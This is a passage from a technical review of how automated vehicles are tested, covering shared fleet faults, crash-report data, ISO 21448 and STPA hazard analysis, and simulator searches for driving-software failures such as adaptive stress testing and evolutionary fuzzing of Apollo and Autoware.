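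Suppose one human driver in a hundred misreads the cones at a lane closure and enters it. If a hundred drivers pass and their errors are independent, one will enter on average, and the chance that seven or more will is about one in 14,000. Now suppose an automated fleet handles 99 of every hundred closures correctly but always misreads the other one. Its average error rate is the same, but if a hundred of its cars reach that closure, all of them will enter. Real traffic lies between these extremes, because people follow one another into mistakes and cars with identical software approach a closure from different positions. A shared fault explains the seven entries in the Bay Area on one day much more easily than seven unrelated errors do.

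A large fleet also encounters rare conditions quickly. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The agency inferred from this mileage and its discussions with Waymo that similar incidents had probably happened before. If the trigger for a fault occurs once in a million miles, a fleet with that mileage would encounter it about twice a week, while a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 77 years.

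Shared faults make it harder to estimate a failure rate from miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same small chance of a death. If failures cluster around particular conditions, a long record without failures may only mean that the fleet has not yet encountered those conditions. When a cluster does appear, counting its failures as independent exaggerates how much the tester has learned about the overall rate.

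Because the cars share software, a single scenario that makes it fail can expose a weakness in thousands of them, and a successful repair reaches them all within weeks. But a new mistake can spread just as quickly. The school-bus fault reached the fleet through an ordinary software release, so a car that passed a test on last month's version may fail it on this month's.

### Other drivers around automated cars

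An automated car can contribute to a crash in which someone else runs into it. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise that included three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. Cruise recalled its fleet in August 2024 over unexpected braking. Rear-end crashes are among the most common in human records, and the usual explanation is that the following driver was too close or not looking. A test based on those records would vary the following driver's attention, but it probably wouldn't have the car in front brake in response to someone behind it.

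Rear-end collisions were also common in early Californian data. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) covers 26 collisions that companies reported to the state's DMV while testing their vehicles. About three in five were rear-end collisions, mostly with another driver hitting the test car. Some automated cars probably do brake in ways that surprise people, but this share alone cannot establish it.

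Human drivers might have ten crashes over some distance, including three in which another car hits theirs from behind. If software drove instead and prevented six of the other seven crashes but none of those three, four crashes would remain. The share of rear impacts would rise from 30% to 75%, even though their number would not change. To find out whether automated cars are hit from behind more often, an analyst has to compare their rear impacts per mile with those of human-driven cars on the same streets at the same times. The analyst must also count minor contacts equally for both, including those that human drivers rarely report.

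NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, extended such reporting nationwide. It requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in control or shortly after it gives up control. The reports do not include miles driven, and NHTSA relaxed the rules for minor damage in 2025, so a later fall in reports does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) combines federal and Californian reports to compare 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It found that automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most of the situations compared, but that their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

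These figures could mean that cameras work poorly in low light or that planners handle turns badly, but they could also reflect where and when the vehicles were driving. The comparison is based on crashes alone and does not account for how many miles each group drove at dusk or how many turns it made. A taxi or test car in a dense city turns far more often than a commuter on a motorway, so a larger share of its crashes would happen in turns even if each turn were equally safe. The results are a good reason to run more tests at dusk and at junctions, but they do not measure the risk of driving in those conditions.

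### Crash reports from automated vehicles

One objection to the claim that crash records miss automation's failures is that automated vehicles now have crash records of their own. These are in some respects much better than human ones. An automated car records what its sensors detected and what its software calculated, so its developers do not have to guess whether it braked. The reports also arrive quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. A child in the road near a school is also one of the first scenarios an engineer would take from human crash records, which remain necessary for testing such familiar dangers.

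Only part of that evidence is public, however. A report under the Standing General Order contains a short description and some coded details, but the company keeps the sensor recordings. Another developer can learn from the description that a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, but cannot replay the sensor data to see whether its own software would have tracked her. The cause of the failure also may not apply to another developer's car, since a car with its lidar mounted elsewhere has different blind spots.

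Crash reports also leave out failures that do not end in a crash. The 12 citations for passing school buses and the 11 autumn entries into closed freeway lanes involved no collisions. NHTSA learned of such events from sources including video, police citations and the company's own monitoring. A database of automated-vehicle crashes would not have included these faults until a car hit, for example, a child or a construction worker.

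Records of automated-vehicle failures also go out of date quickly because the software changes, whereas a human crash from 2010 is still useful because people have not changed much since then. The school-bus fault was in software releases issued over less than three months. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, covered cars with software from before November 7, 2024, because they might hit chains and gates.

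Old failures are still worth keeping as tests, because a later release may bring them back. The freeway closures show why engineers should also vary them. After the Phoenix events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how its cars responded to closures. Four weeks later, seven cars entered a construction zone in the Bay Area by driving between cones. An exact replay of the Phoenix events would have tested whether a car recognised a ramp closure sign, but not whether it would drive between cones into a construction zone. To anticipate the second failure, engineers would have had to ask what else could lead the software to enter a closed lane.

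## Deriving scenarios from hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers start from an outcome they want to prevent, such as a car entering a closed lane, and work back through the system's design to find conditions that could cause it. They then turn those conditions into tests. Because they work from a description of the system rather than crash records, they can do this before any car has entered a closed lane.

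### Danger with nothing broken

Car makers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error. It is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it works as designed, but an automated vehicle can work as designed and still misread a situation. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), addresses this problem. It covers functional insufficiencies, the term Koopman applied to the Cruise crash. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

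A functional insufficiency may lie in the specification. If engineers never included an unusual road sign, the car has no proper response to it. It may also lie in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. Either kind can stay harmless for years until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle, so test drives past other signs would not reveal the problem.

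Triggering conditions need not look dangerous. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) used a method from an annex to the standard to derive a highway lane change in clear weather, daylight and light traffic, where the only difficulty is missing lane markings.

The standard divides the scenarios in a system's operational design domain into four areas, by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves between areas. When a simulated layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, engineers have found a previously unknown hazardous scenario.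 They record it, which makes it known, and then change the system until the scenario is no longer hazardous.

Nobody can count the scenarios that are still unknown, and a software update can add more, as happened with the update that caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of the methods suggested in ISO 21448 for finding triggering conditions. Nancy Leveson developed STPA in 2004, according to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which applied it to fully automated vehicles.

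STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its engines when it touched the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors in its legs would produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

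A car driving beside a freeway lane closed by cones can illustrate the method's steps. The example relies on hindsight, because Waymo's construction-zone recall had already revealed the fault.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, including to road workers. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Driving in a closed lane is a hazard even if the lane is empty, and so is failing to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. A camera missing a cone is one of many possible causes rather than a hazard. Analysts start with hazards because starting with causes makes it easy to overlook some. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

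Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Here the planner is the controller. It sends commands to the steering and brakes and receives feedback from perception. It also keeps a process model, its current estimate of which lanes are open and where other vehicles are going. Remote staff may be able to give the planner instructions.

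The analysts then examine every command in the diagram for ways it could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. For a command to change lanes, they might be:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The planner stays in its lane when cones are closing that lane ahead |
| The command is wrong in this context | The planner moves into the next lane when cones have closed it |
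| The timing or order is wrong | The planner leaves a closing lane only after passing the first cones |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The planner keeps steering after reaching the open lane and crosses the cones on the far side |

The context matters because changing lanes is normally safe. In the last step, analysts look for reasons why an unsafe control action might happen. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these reasons by their place in the control loop. For a planner that enters a closed lane, they could be:

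| Where the problem lies | Causal scenario |
|---|---|
| The planner's decision | Perception reports the closure correctly, but the planner treats a fast car behind as the greater danger |
| Feedback to the planner | Perception reports individual cones but no closed lane, because the gaps between them are wide |
| Transmission of the command | The planner cancels a lane change, but the steering carries out the earlier command |
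| The vehicle itself | The planner gives no such command, but the car slides into the closed lane on loose gravel |

The problems with the planner's decision and its feedback resemble the two causes in Waymo's recall report. An analyst at the start of 2026 could have made the same table, but would not have known which row to investigate first. Waymo's report does not identify the competing freeway hazards, so the fast car is invented.

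### From a cause to a runnable test

To test the planner's decision, engineers have to make the closed lane tempting. Suppose the freeway has three lanes. Cones close the right-hand lane, the ego vehicle is in the middle one, and a lorry alongside blocks the left. A fast car then approaches from behind in the middle lane. Illustrative values might be:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
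|---|---|---|
| Distance between cones | 10–40 m | 30 m |
| Distance from the closure sign to the first cone | 100–800 m | 300 m |
| Speed of ego vehicle | 20–29 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Closing speed of the car behind | 5–20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Gap when that car appears | 30–100 m | 50 m |

In the concrete scenario, the driver behind has five seconds before a collision. After a 1.5-second reaction time, 35 m remain, and the driver needs to brake at only 1.4 m/s². The ego vehicle can therefore stay in its lane, so crossing the cones counts as a failure. The simulation has to be closed-loop so that the car behind can brake.

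At the dangerous end of the ranges, the car behind starts 30 m away, closes at 20 m/s and hits the automated vehicle after 1.5 seconds, before its driver has begun to brake. An empty closed lane might then be the safest place to go. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to exclude such cases or judge them differently, or they will record failures that don't reflect a fault in the automated vehicle.

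If the ego vehicle enters the closed lane, the test should continue, to measure how fast the vehicle drives there and whether it stops. Waymo's June update also made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, according to NHTSA's recall report.

A few comparison runs help identify the cause. If the car enters the closed lane even without a fast car behind it, it has probably failed to recognise the closure. If it enters only when the fast car is there, the planner's priorities are the more likely cause. Engineers can check this by giving the planner a flawless description of the closure. If the car still crosses the cones, perception errors are not the cause.

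*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) introduced an open-source tool that produces test cases from the results of an STPA. However, somebody still has to choose ranges of values that make the test both difficult and fair.

### Building scenarios from a catalogue of elements

STPA starts with a possible failure and adds the surroundings that might cause it. Engineers can also work in the other direction by listing everything a road scene may contain and combining the items.

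Scenario generators often use an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. *Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of scenario generation, lists ontologies alongside expert knowledge and traffic rules as traditional sources of scenarios. An ontology might specify that a row of cones can close a lane and that a freeway has no pedestrian crossings. A generator can then place cones in sensible positions and reject a pedestrian crossing on a freeway.

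The relations in an ontology determine which unusual scenarios a generator can produce from it. If the ontology stores the direction a vehicle faces separately from the direction it moves, the generator can produce a pickup being towed backwards, a situation that Waymo's prediction software failed to handle in Phoenix. The generator will never produce that scenario if the ontology's designers assumed that the two directions always match.

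Many engineers organise the elements of a scenario with a layered road model from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. Its layers are the shape of the road, fixed equipment such as signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects including other road users, weather and light, and digital information. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines these layers with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios, each with pass/fail criteria. It also proposes labelling recorded drives in the same way, so developers could see which behaviours and conditions their fleet has encountered.

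A layered model makes it easy to add parameters, which brings back the problem of too many combinations. The cone test has five parameters. Rain, low sun, road grip, dirt on the cones and the lorry's position would bring the total to ten. Five values for each would give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At a minute per test, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that each pair of values from two different parameters appear together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair of parameters, and a well-designed set of 45 tests is enough to cover them all.

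The smaller test set can miss faults that need three or more conditions together. For example, the planner might enter the closed lane only when the cones are far apart, the car behind is closing fast and the lorry is directly alongside. With five values each, these three parameters have 125 combinations. A set of 45 tests can cover at most 36% of them, so it may well miss the dangerous one. Covering every combination of three parameters would take at least 125 tests, and even those could miss a fault that appears only between two of the chosen values. Automated search tries to solve this by using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

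Claims of complete coverage depend on what the tester counts. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) started from a conventional hazard and risk assessment and used a language model to turn the resulting scenarios into code for CARLA, a driving simulator. The tests varied the speeds of the car and of the pedestrian or cyclist, the angle of approach, the initial distance and the time of appearance. The step sizes chosen for these variables allow 15,120 combinations, so the roughly 1,000 tests covered at most about 7% of them.

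They nevertheless report 100% coverage of the parameter space, because they count each parameter separately and every individual value appeared in some test. Since no parameter had more than nine values, nine tests could have achieved the same score. They also tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a more informative figure but depends on how well they chose those combinations.

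### Evidence that the analysis finds more

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, often in software. One older method is fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through combinations of failed parts. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. These comparisons are the most persuasive, but the handbook does not say how many there were. It also reports that STPA was much cheaper.

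The Japanese space agency JAXA tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. According to a presentation hosted by NTNU, a Norwegian university, STPA found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, along with design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. Thomas lists 14 projects that used the more structured way of building causal scenarios, including work on automated vehicles with the chipmaker Renesas and the software company Codethink. He reports that each uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

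Much of this evidence comes from the people who developed the method, and independent controlled comparisons are scarce. A longer list of causes is not necessarily better, because some may never occur on a road. A stronger test would be to give separate teams the design of an automated vehicle before its release and later compare their predictions with its actual failures. Waymo's recalls would suit such a study, provided the teams had not heard of them.

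### Where the analysis falls short

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. That may be true of the types, but analysts still have to think of the contexts. An analyst who never thinks of cones will not write "when cones have closed the lane". Thomas's simplest suggestion for finding causes is to ask experts on the system, who needed less than 15 minutes on one project. Going through the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model and inputs in turn is more thorough. This makes it harder to miss a possibility, but the analysts still have to take unlikely answers seriously, which Cruise's staff had failed to do.

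STPA also provides no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and deliberately leave out likelihood, with good reason, because software does not fail at random like a worn part. Thomas imagines an assessment of the Mars lander that assumes three sensors must fail together and puts the chance at one in a billion. That figure would have been useless, because the software could receive a false signal from working sensors.

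Developers with hundreds of causal scenarios have to decide which to test first, and ranking them by the seriousness of the loss only partly settles the order. They also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO suggests that they might derive an acceptable crash rate from traffic statistics, and the bibliography of ISO 21448 includes GIDAS and other crash databases. Hazard analysis can produce scenarios without crash records, but developers may still need those records to decide how much risk is acceptable.

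Faults inside learned components are the hardest to find through hazard analysis. An expert can read a planner's hand-written rules and explain why it might rank a fast car above a row of cones, but a neural network trained on examples has no such rules to read. Patel and colleagues note that learned components may react unpredictably to new events and inconsistently to similar inputs. An analyst can predict that perception will sometimes miss a closure, but not that it will miss one with cones 30 m apart and recognise one with cones 28 m apart. Analysts can still specify the unsafe action and the conditions to vary, but engineers have to run the system to find the values at which it fails.

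## Searching a simulator for failures

Once engineers know which conditions to vary, a program can search for the values at which the driving software fails. The program picks a value for each parameter of a logical scenario, which gives a list of numbers x that defines a concrete scenario. It runs the software in simulation and computes a danger score f(x), which is higher the closer the run came to a crash. It then uses the scores so far to choose the next test, looking for values of x that make f(x) large. Nobody can write f as a formula, because it depends on everything the software does during the run, so the program treats the software as a black box and can evaluate f only by running tests.

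The time each test takes limits how many scenarios a search can try. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware Mini, a compact version of the open-source driving software Autoware, in the CARLA simulator. Each test took about 30 seconds, so a three-hour search ran about 360 tests. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA tends to run slower than real time, and that one run took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving.

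### Choosing the next test

Random sampling requires no assumptions about where the failures are. If they fill 1% of the parameter space, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. At 30 seconds per test, that takes two and a half hours. If they fill 0.01%, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests and more than ten days. Random sampling cannot get stuck on one failure, because each test is chosen without using the results of the others.

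Evolutionary search works in generations. Sorokin and colleagues started with 20 scenarios spread across the parameter ranges. Their program was more likely to pick the more dangerous ones as parents. It mixed the parameter values of two parents, changed some values slightly, ran the new scenarios and kept the most dangerous ones for the next generation. This method assumes that near misses lie close to crashes in the parameter space, which is often true. Naziri and Stocco (2025) relied on the same assumption in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They searched around predicted near misses in CARLA and exposed 129% more failures than a random approach.

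An evolutionary search gets stuck when the descendants of a few crashes replace all the other scenarios, leaving a population of slight variations on one failure. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counters this by discarding a new scenario unless its parameters differ from those of earlier ones by at least 1.5% on average. This prevents near-copies, but the population can still stay in one region of the search space.

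Bayesian optimisation suits tests that take a lot of time or computing power to run. It fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of every untested scenario and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, choose the next test by drawing a random curve consistent with the scores so far and testing the scenario at its highest point. The curves vary widely where the model is uncertain, so the highest point sometimes falls among scenarios unlike those already tested. A rule that selects tests only by how likely they are to beat the best score can keep returning to the same peak.

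Awasthi and colleagues found the failures of a motion planner on a straight two-lane highway with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid needed. But they had run the full grid first, so they could stop a search once it had hit every cluster of failures the grid had revealed. Someone testing new software would have no such grid and would not know when to stop.

The surrogate also assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. In the usual version, if two scenarios differ by d in one parameter, the correlation between their scores is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length that the program estimates from the data. If ℓ is 5 m for the distance between cones, the scores at 28 m and 30 m have a correlation of 0.92. After a safe result at 28 m, the model therefore assigns a very high probability to 30 m being safe too. If the perception network recognises a closed lane at 28 m but misses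 it at 30 m, the search may never test 30 m.

### Adaptive stress testing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test software that prevents mid-air collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems.

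A search agent chooses disturbances while the simulation runs, rather than following a scenario fixed in advance. In the 2019 study, a car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph as one or two pedestrians crossed. At every time step, the agent chose six numbers for each pedestrian: the acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator applied them, the car reacted, and the simulator indicated whether a collision had occurred. A probability model p described how common each disturbance would be in reality.

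The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the reward, which in simplified form is:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent applies a disturbance xₜ | log p(xₜ) |
| The run reaches a failure | 0 |
| Time runs out without a failure | −α − β × distance from a failure |

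The penalty α is so large that any path to a failure has a higher total reward than a path without one. The distance term is optional and guides the agent before it has found a crash. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a path that ends in failure is the logarithm of that path's probability. The path with the highest reward is therefore the most likely path to failure.

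Suppose a run has three steps, and each disturbance is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A crash occurs if the three add up to at least 3. Each disturbance contributes −x²/2 to the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every three-step path:

- (1, 1, 1) earns −(1 + 1 + 1)/2 = −1.5
- (4, 0, 0) earns −(16 + 0 + 0)/2 = −8

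Both paths end in a crash, but (1, 1, 1) is about 665 (e⁶·⁵) times as probable as (4, 0, 0), and it is the most probable of all the crashing paths. The path (0, 0, 0) is more probable still, but it ends without a crash and incurs the penalty. If α were 5, an agent that had found (4, 0, 0) but not (1, 1, 1) would score higher by causing no crash. The crosswalk study set α at 10,000.

The exact form of the reward can change which path the agent chooses. The crosswalk study replaced the log-probability with a simpler function, which for a single disturbance of this kind is −log(1 + |x|). With this function, the total reward is −1.6 for (4, 0, 0) and −2.1 for (1, 1, 1), so the agent would choose (4, 0, 0), the less likely path.

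Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound applies to each path separately and gives little information about the total probability of failure. In the example, 4.2% of random runs end in a crash, because a great many less likely paths also add up to 3 or more. Estimating the total requires different methods.

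The answer also depends on p. The crosswalk study assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, whatever the car does, and the researchers say a more realistic model is needed. They tested a simple car-following rule that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the agent found collisions with people who moved quickly off the kerb. This demonstrated the search method on a weakness the researchers already knew about.

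*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a variant that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers could use it to compare a new release with the previous one.

### Searches on Apollo and Autoware

Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DynNPC*, tested Apollo 8.0, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with all its modules running in the LGSVL simulator. In older search methods, the other cars' movements are usually fixed before the run. DynNPC lets those cars choose their manoeuvres during the run, in response to traffic lights and the ego vehicle, while an evolutionary search sets the starting conditions. The researchers compared it with four earlier methods over 12-hour searches, repeated five times. A violation could be a collision, a red light, driving over a prohibited line or failing to reach the destination in time. These are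 the averages per search on a straight road:

| Method | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Distinct patterns caused by Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 246 | 37 | 4.8 |
| AutoFuzz | 161 | 28 | 3.0 |
| CRISCO | 138 | 67 | 6.6 |
| BehAVExplor | 102 | 76 | 10.2 |
| DynNPC | 190 | 153 | 11.8 |

AV-Fuzzer found the most violations but ranked fourth in distinct patterns. BehAVExplor, which favours tests that make the ego vehicle do something new, found the fewest violations and the second-most patterns. When Lu and colleagues replaced DynNPC's evolutionary search with random starting conditions, the modified version ran more scenarios but found only 5.8 patterns.

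Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini with a pedestrian crossing the road and varied three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. They counted a failure whenever the moving car came within a metre of the pedestrian, so not all failures were collisions. An evolutionary search in CARLA found an average of 76 failures in three hours. A search that used a surrogate model to predict some scores instead of running the simulations found 164.

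SimFusion, the paper's own method, found 247 failures. It uses a second, simpler simulator that is almost twice as fast, and runs a test there only if a trained classifier predicts that both simulators will produce the same pass-or-fail result. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours. SimFusion took 62 seconds per failure when that time was spread over six searches, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method, including its own training.

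### One failure found many times

Many of the 247 failures must be near-duplicates, since the search space has only three parameters. Sorokin and colleagues therefore grouped the failures by features such as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian, and measured what share of the groups each method reached. The surrogate method found twice as many failures as the plain CARLA search but reached only 11% of the groups, while the plain search reached 60% and SimFusion reached 94%.

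Adaptive stress testing has the same problem in a severe form. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used it to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for paths that differed from those already found. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were of the same kind, in four a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the cars came too close to each other.

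Humeniuk and colleagues remove duplicate failures in two stages. They first compare the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the eight steps before the collision, using a threshold set with about 100 hand-sorted examples. They then convert each remaining failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and group sequences that differ by only a few edits. This reduced about 200 unique failures to about 12 kinds for each of two controllers. Both were small learned controllers in a two-dimensional simulator, not full driving software. In one comparison, evolutionary search over the starting conditions found 31% more failures than random search, but the number of kinds did not differ significantly.

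Researchers have no standard rule for counting distinct failures. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates collisions by the point of impact, relative speed and angle, so one fault may count several times if it leads to different impacts. Lu and colleagues put two violations in the same pattern only if the type of violation, the other cars' manoeuvres and the faulty module all match. Even so, four of their 20 patterns involve Apollo labelling a slow-moving car as one it could ignore, so a single repair might fix all four. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a developer who wants to know how many repairs are needed has to trace each failure to its cause.

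### Crashes the software did not cause

A search that rewards any collision tends to find scenarios in which other cars ram the ego vehicle. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles. *AuthSim* (2025) describes the same pattern of deliberate rear-end and side impacts, which give developers nothing to fix.

Lu and colleagues assessed violations after they occurred, using one tool based on a language model to decide whether Apollo had caused them and another to trace collisions to a module. They examined the other violations by hand. Corso and colleagues instead changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken formal safe-driving rules for long enough beforehand.

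A search can also restrict the other cars. By default, DynNPC requires them to keep 30 m from the ego vehicle when they brake or change lanes in front of it. About a fifth of the violations it found were still the other car's fault. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the other car cut in closer than a calculated safe distance, which allows for that car then braking to a stop.

Such limits can also remove useful tests. In the cut-in described at the start, the other car enters 20 m ahead, and the ego vehicle can avoid a crash with an ordinary stop if it brakes at once. DynNPC would not generate this cut-in. Humeniuk and colleagues would discard the crash as the other driver's fault, because their formula gives a safe distance of 61 m. But software that failed this test would have a fault worth repairing, because it could have avoided the crash even though the other driver created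 the danger.

Simulators also produce false results. The same test may end in a crash on one run and not on the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially unstable in this way, because of simulator bugs and the rendering engine, among other causes. *ICSFuzz* (2024) found vehicle collisions that the simulator's collision detector missed. Some invalid tests are easy to catch in advance. For example, *Bug2Scenario* (2026) checks before each run that no road user starts off the road or overlaps the ego vehicle.

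Testers usually filter out unstable results by repeating the test, and Lu and colleagues replayed their violations to confirm them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs tests in two simulators and treats results on which they agree as more reliable. Both filters can discard real faults, because driving software may itself behave differently from run to run, for example when a message between modules arrives late. If a real fault causes a crash in half of all runs, a tester who requires three crashes in a row will reject it seven times out of eight.

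### Running the real software

Several of the Apollo failures are hard to imagine in a human driver. In one, two cars collided ahead and stopped. Apollo's perception software merged them into a single large obstacle in the next lane and lost track of the car blocking its own lane, so the Apollo car did not stop in time. In another, the Apollo car stopped for a red light just past the stop line, where it could no longer perceive the light, and then drove through the junction. The search found both faults because the perception software was running, and Lu and colleagues did not have to suspect either one in advance.

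Sorokin and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler test would miss many failures. Their fast simulator gives the planner a flawless list of objects and simplifies the vehicle's motion. When they ran the same Autoware scenarios in both simulators, the fast one reproduced only 11% of the failures seen in CARLA, and fewer than 7% of the failures in the fast simulator also occurred in CARLA. In a cut-in scenario, searches that used only the fast simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failures that also occurred in CARLA. Searches in CARLA found 129 failures in about 320 tests. The experiment does not separate the effect of perception from that of vehicle dynamics, and its reference for real failures, CARLA, is also a simulator.

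### Limits of the score and the parameters

A search is guided only by what its score measures. If the score is the distance to other road users, a car that drives through an empty closed lane is rated safe. Scoring the distance to the cones that close the lane would register this failure but may not help the search find it. A planner may keep to the middle of its lane in every test until the car behind approaches fast enough, and then cross the cones. All the tests below that speed get the same score, which gives an evolutionary or Bayesian search no direction, so it does little better than random sampling. Engineers with access to the planner could instead score how close it came to choosing the closed lane, but they would then no longer be treating it as a black box.

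The length of a run also affects which failures a search can find. Lu and colleagues stopped their runs after 30 seconds. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but then moved off too early, and a short run might miss this failure by ending while the car was still waiting.

A search can find only situations that its parameters can describe. The Apollo comparison allowed up to four vehicles and no pedestrians or cyclists, and Sorokin and colleagues' three parameters could not produce a pickup towed backwards. Engineers still need hazard analysis, crash records or imagination to decide what to include. They also need a simulator that lets them change the scenarios. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found evolutionary search promising, but many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not freely modify.

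A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If 300 random tests all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that failures occupy less than about 1% of the parameter space. There is no such simple calculation for 300 tests chosen by an evolutionary search, because most of them may have come from one small, safe region of that space.

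## Adversarial road users built from learned traffic models

A search over a logical scenario varies a few parameters that engineers have chosen. A program can instead control everything another road user does. If it sets a car's acceleration and steering four times a second for 20 seconds, it has 160 numbers to choose, and with four cars it has 640. It can then find conflicts that no engineer described, but most combinations produce driving that would never occur on a road.

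Researchers call a road user an adversary when a program chooses its movements to endanger the ego vehicle. To keep those movements believable, many researchers use a traffic model, a neural network trained on recordings of ordinary driving. The model estimates how likely a movement is, given the road and nearby traffic.

### Balancing danger and realism

Most of these methods minimise a cost of the same general form:

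cost = distance from a conflict + λ × departure from ordinary traffic

The first term falls as the adversary gets closer to hitting the ego vehicle. The second term, weighted by λ, rises as the adversary's movements become less likely in ordinary traffic.

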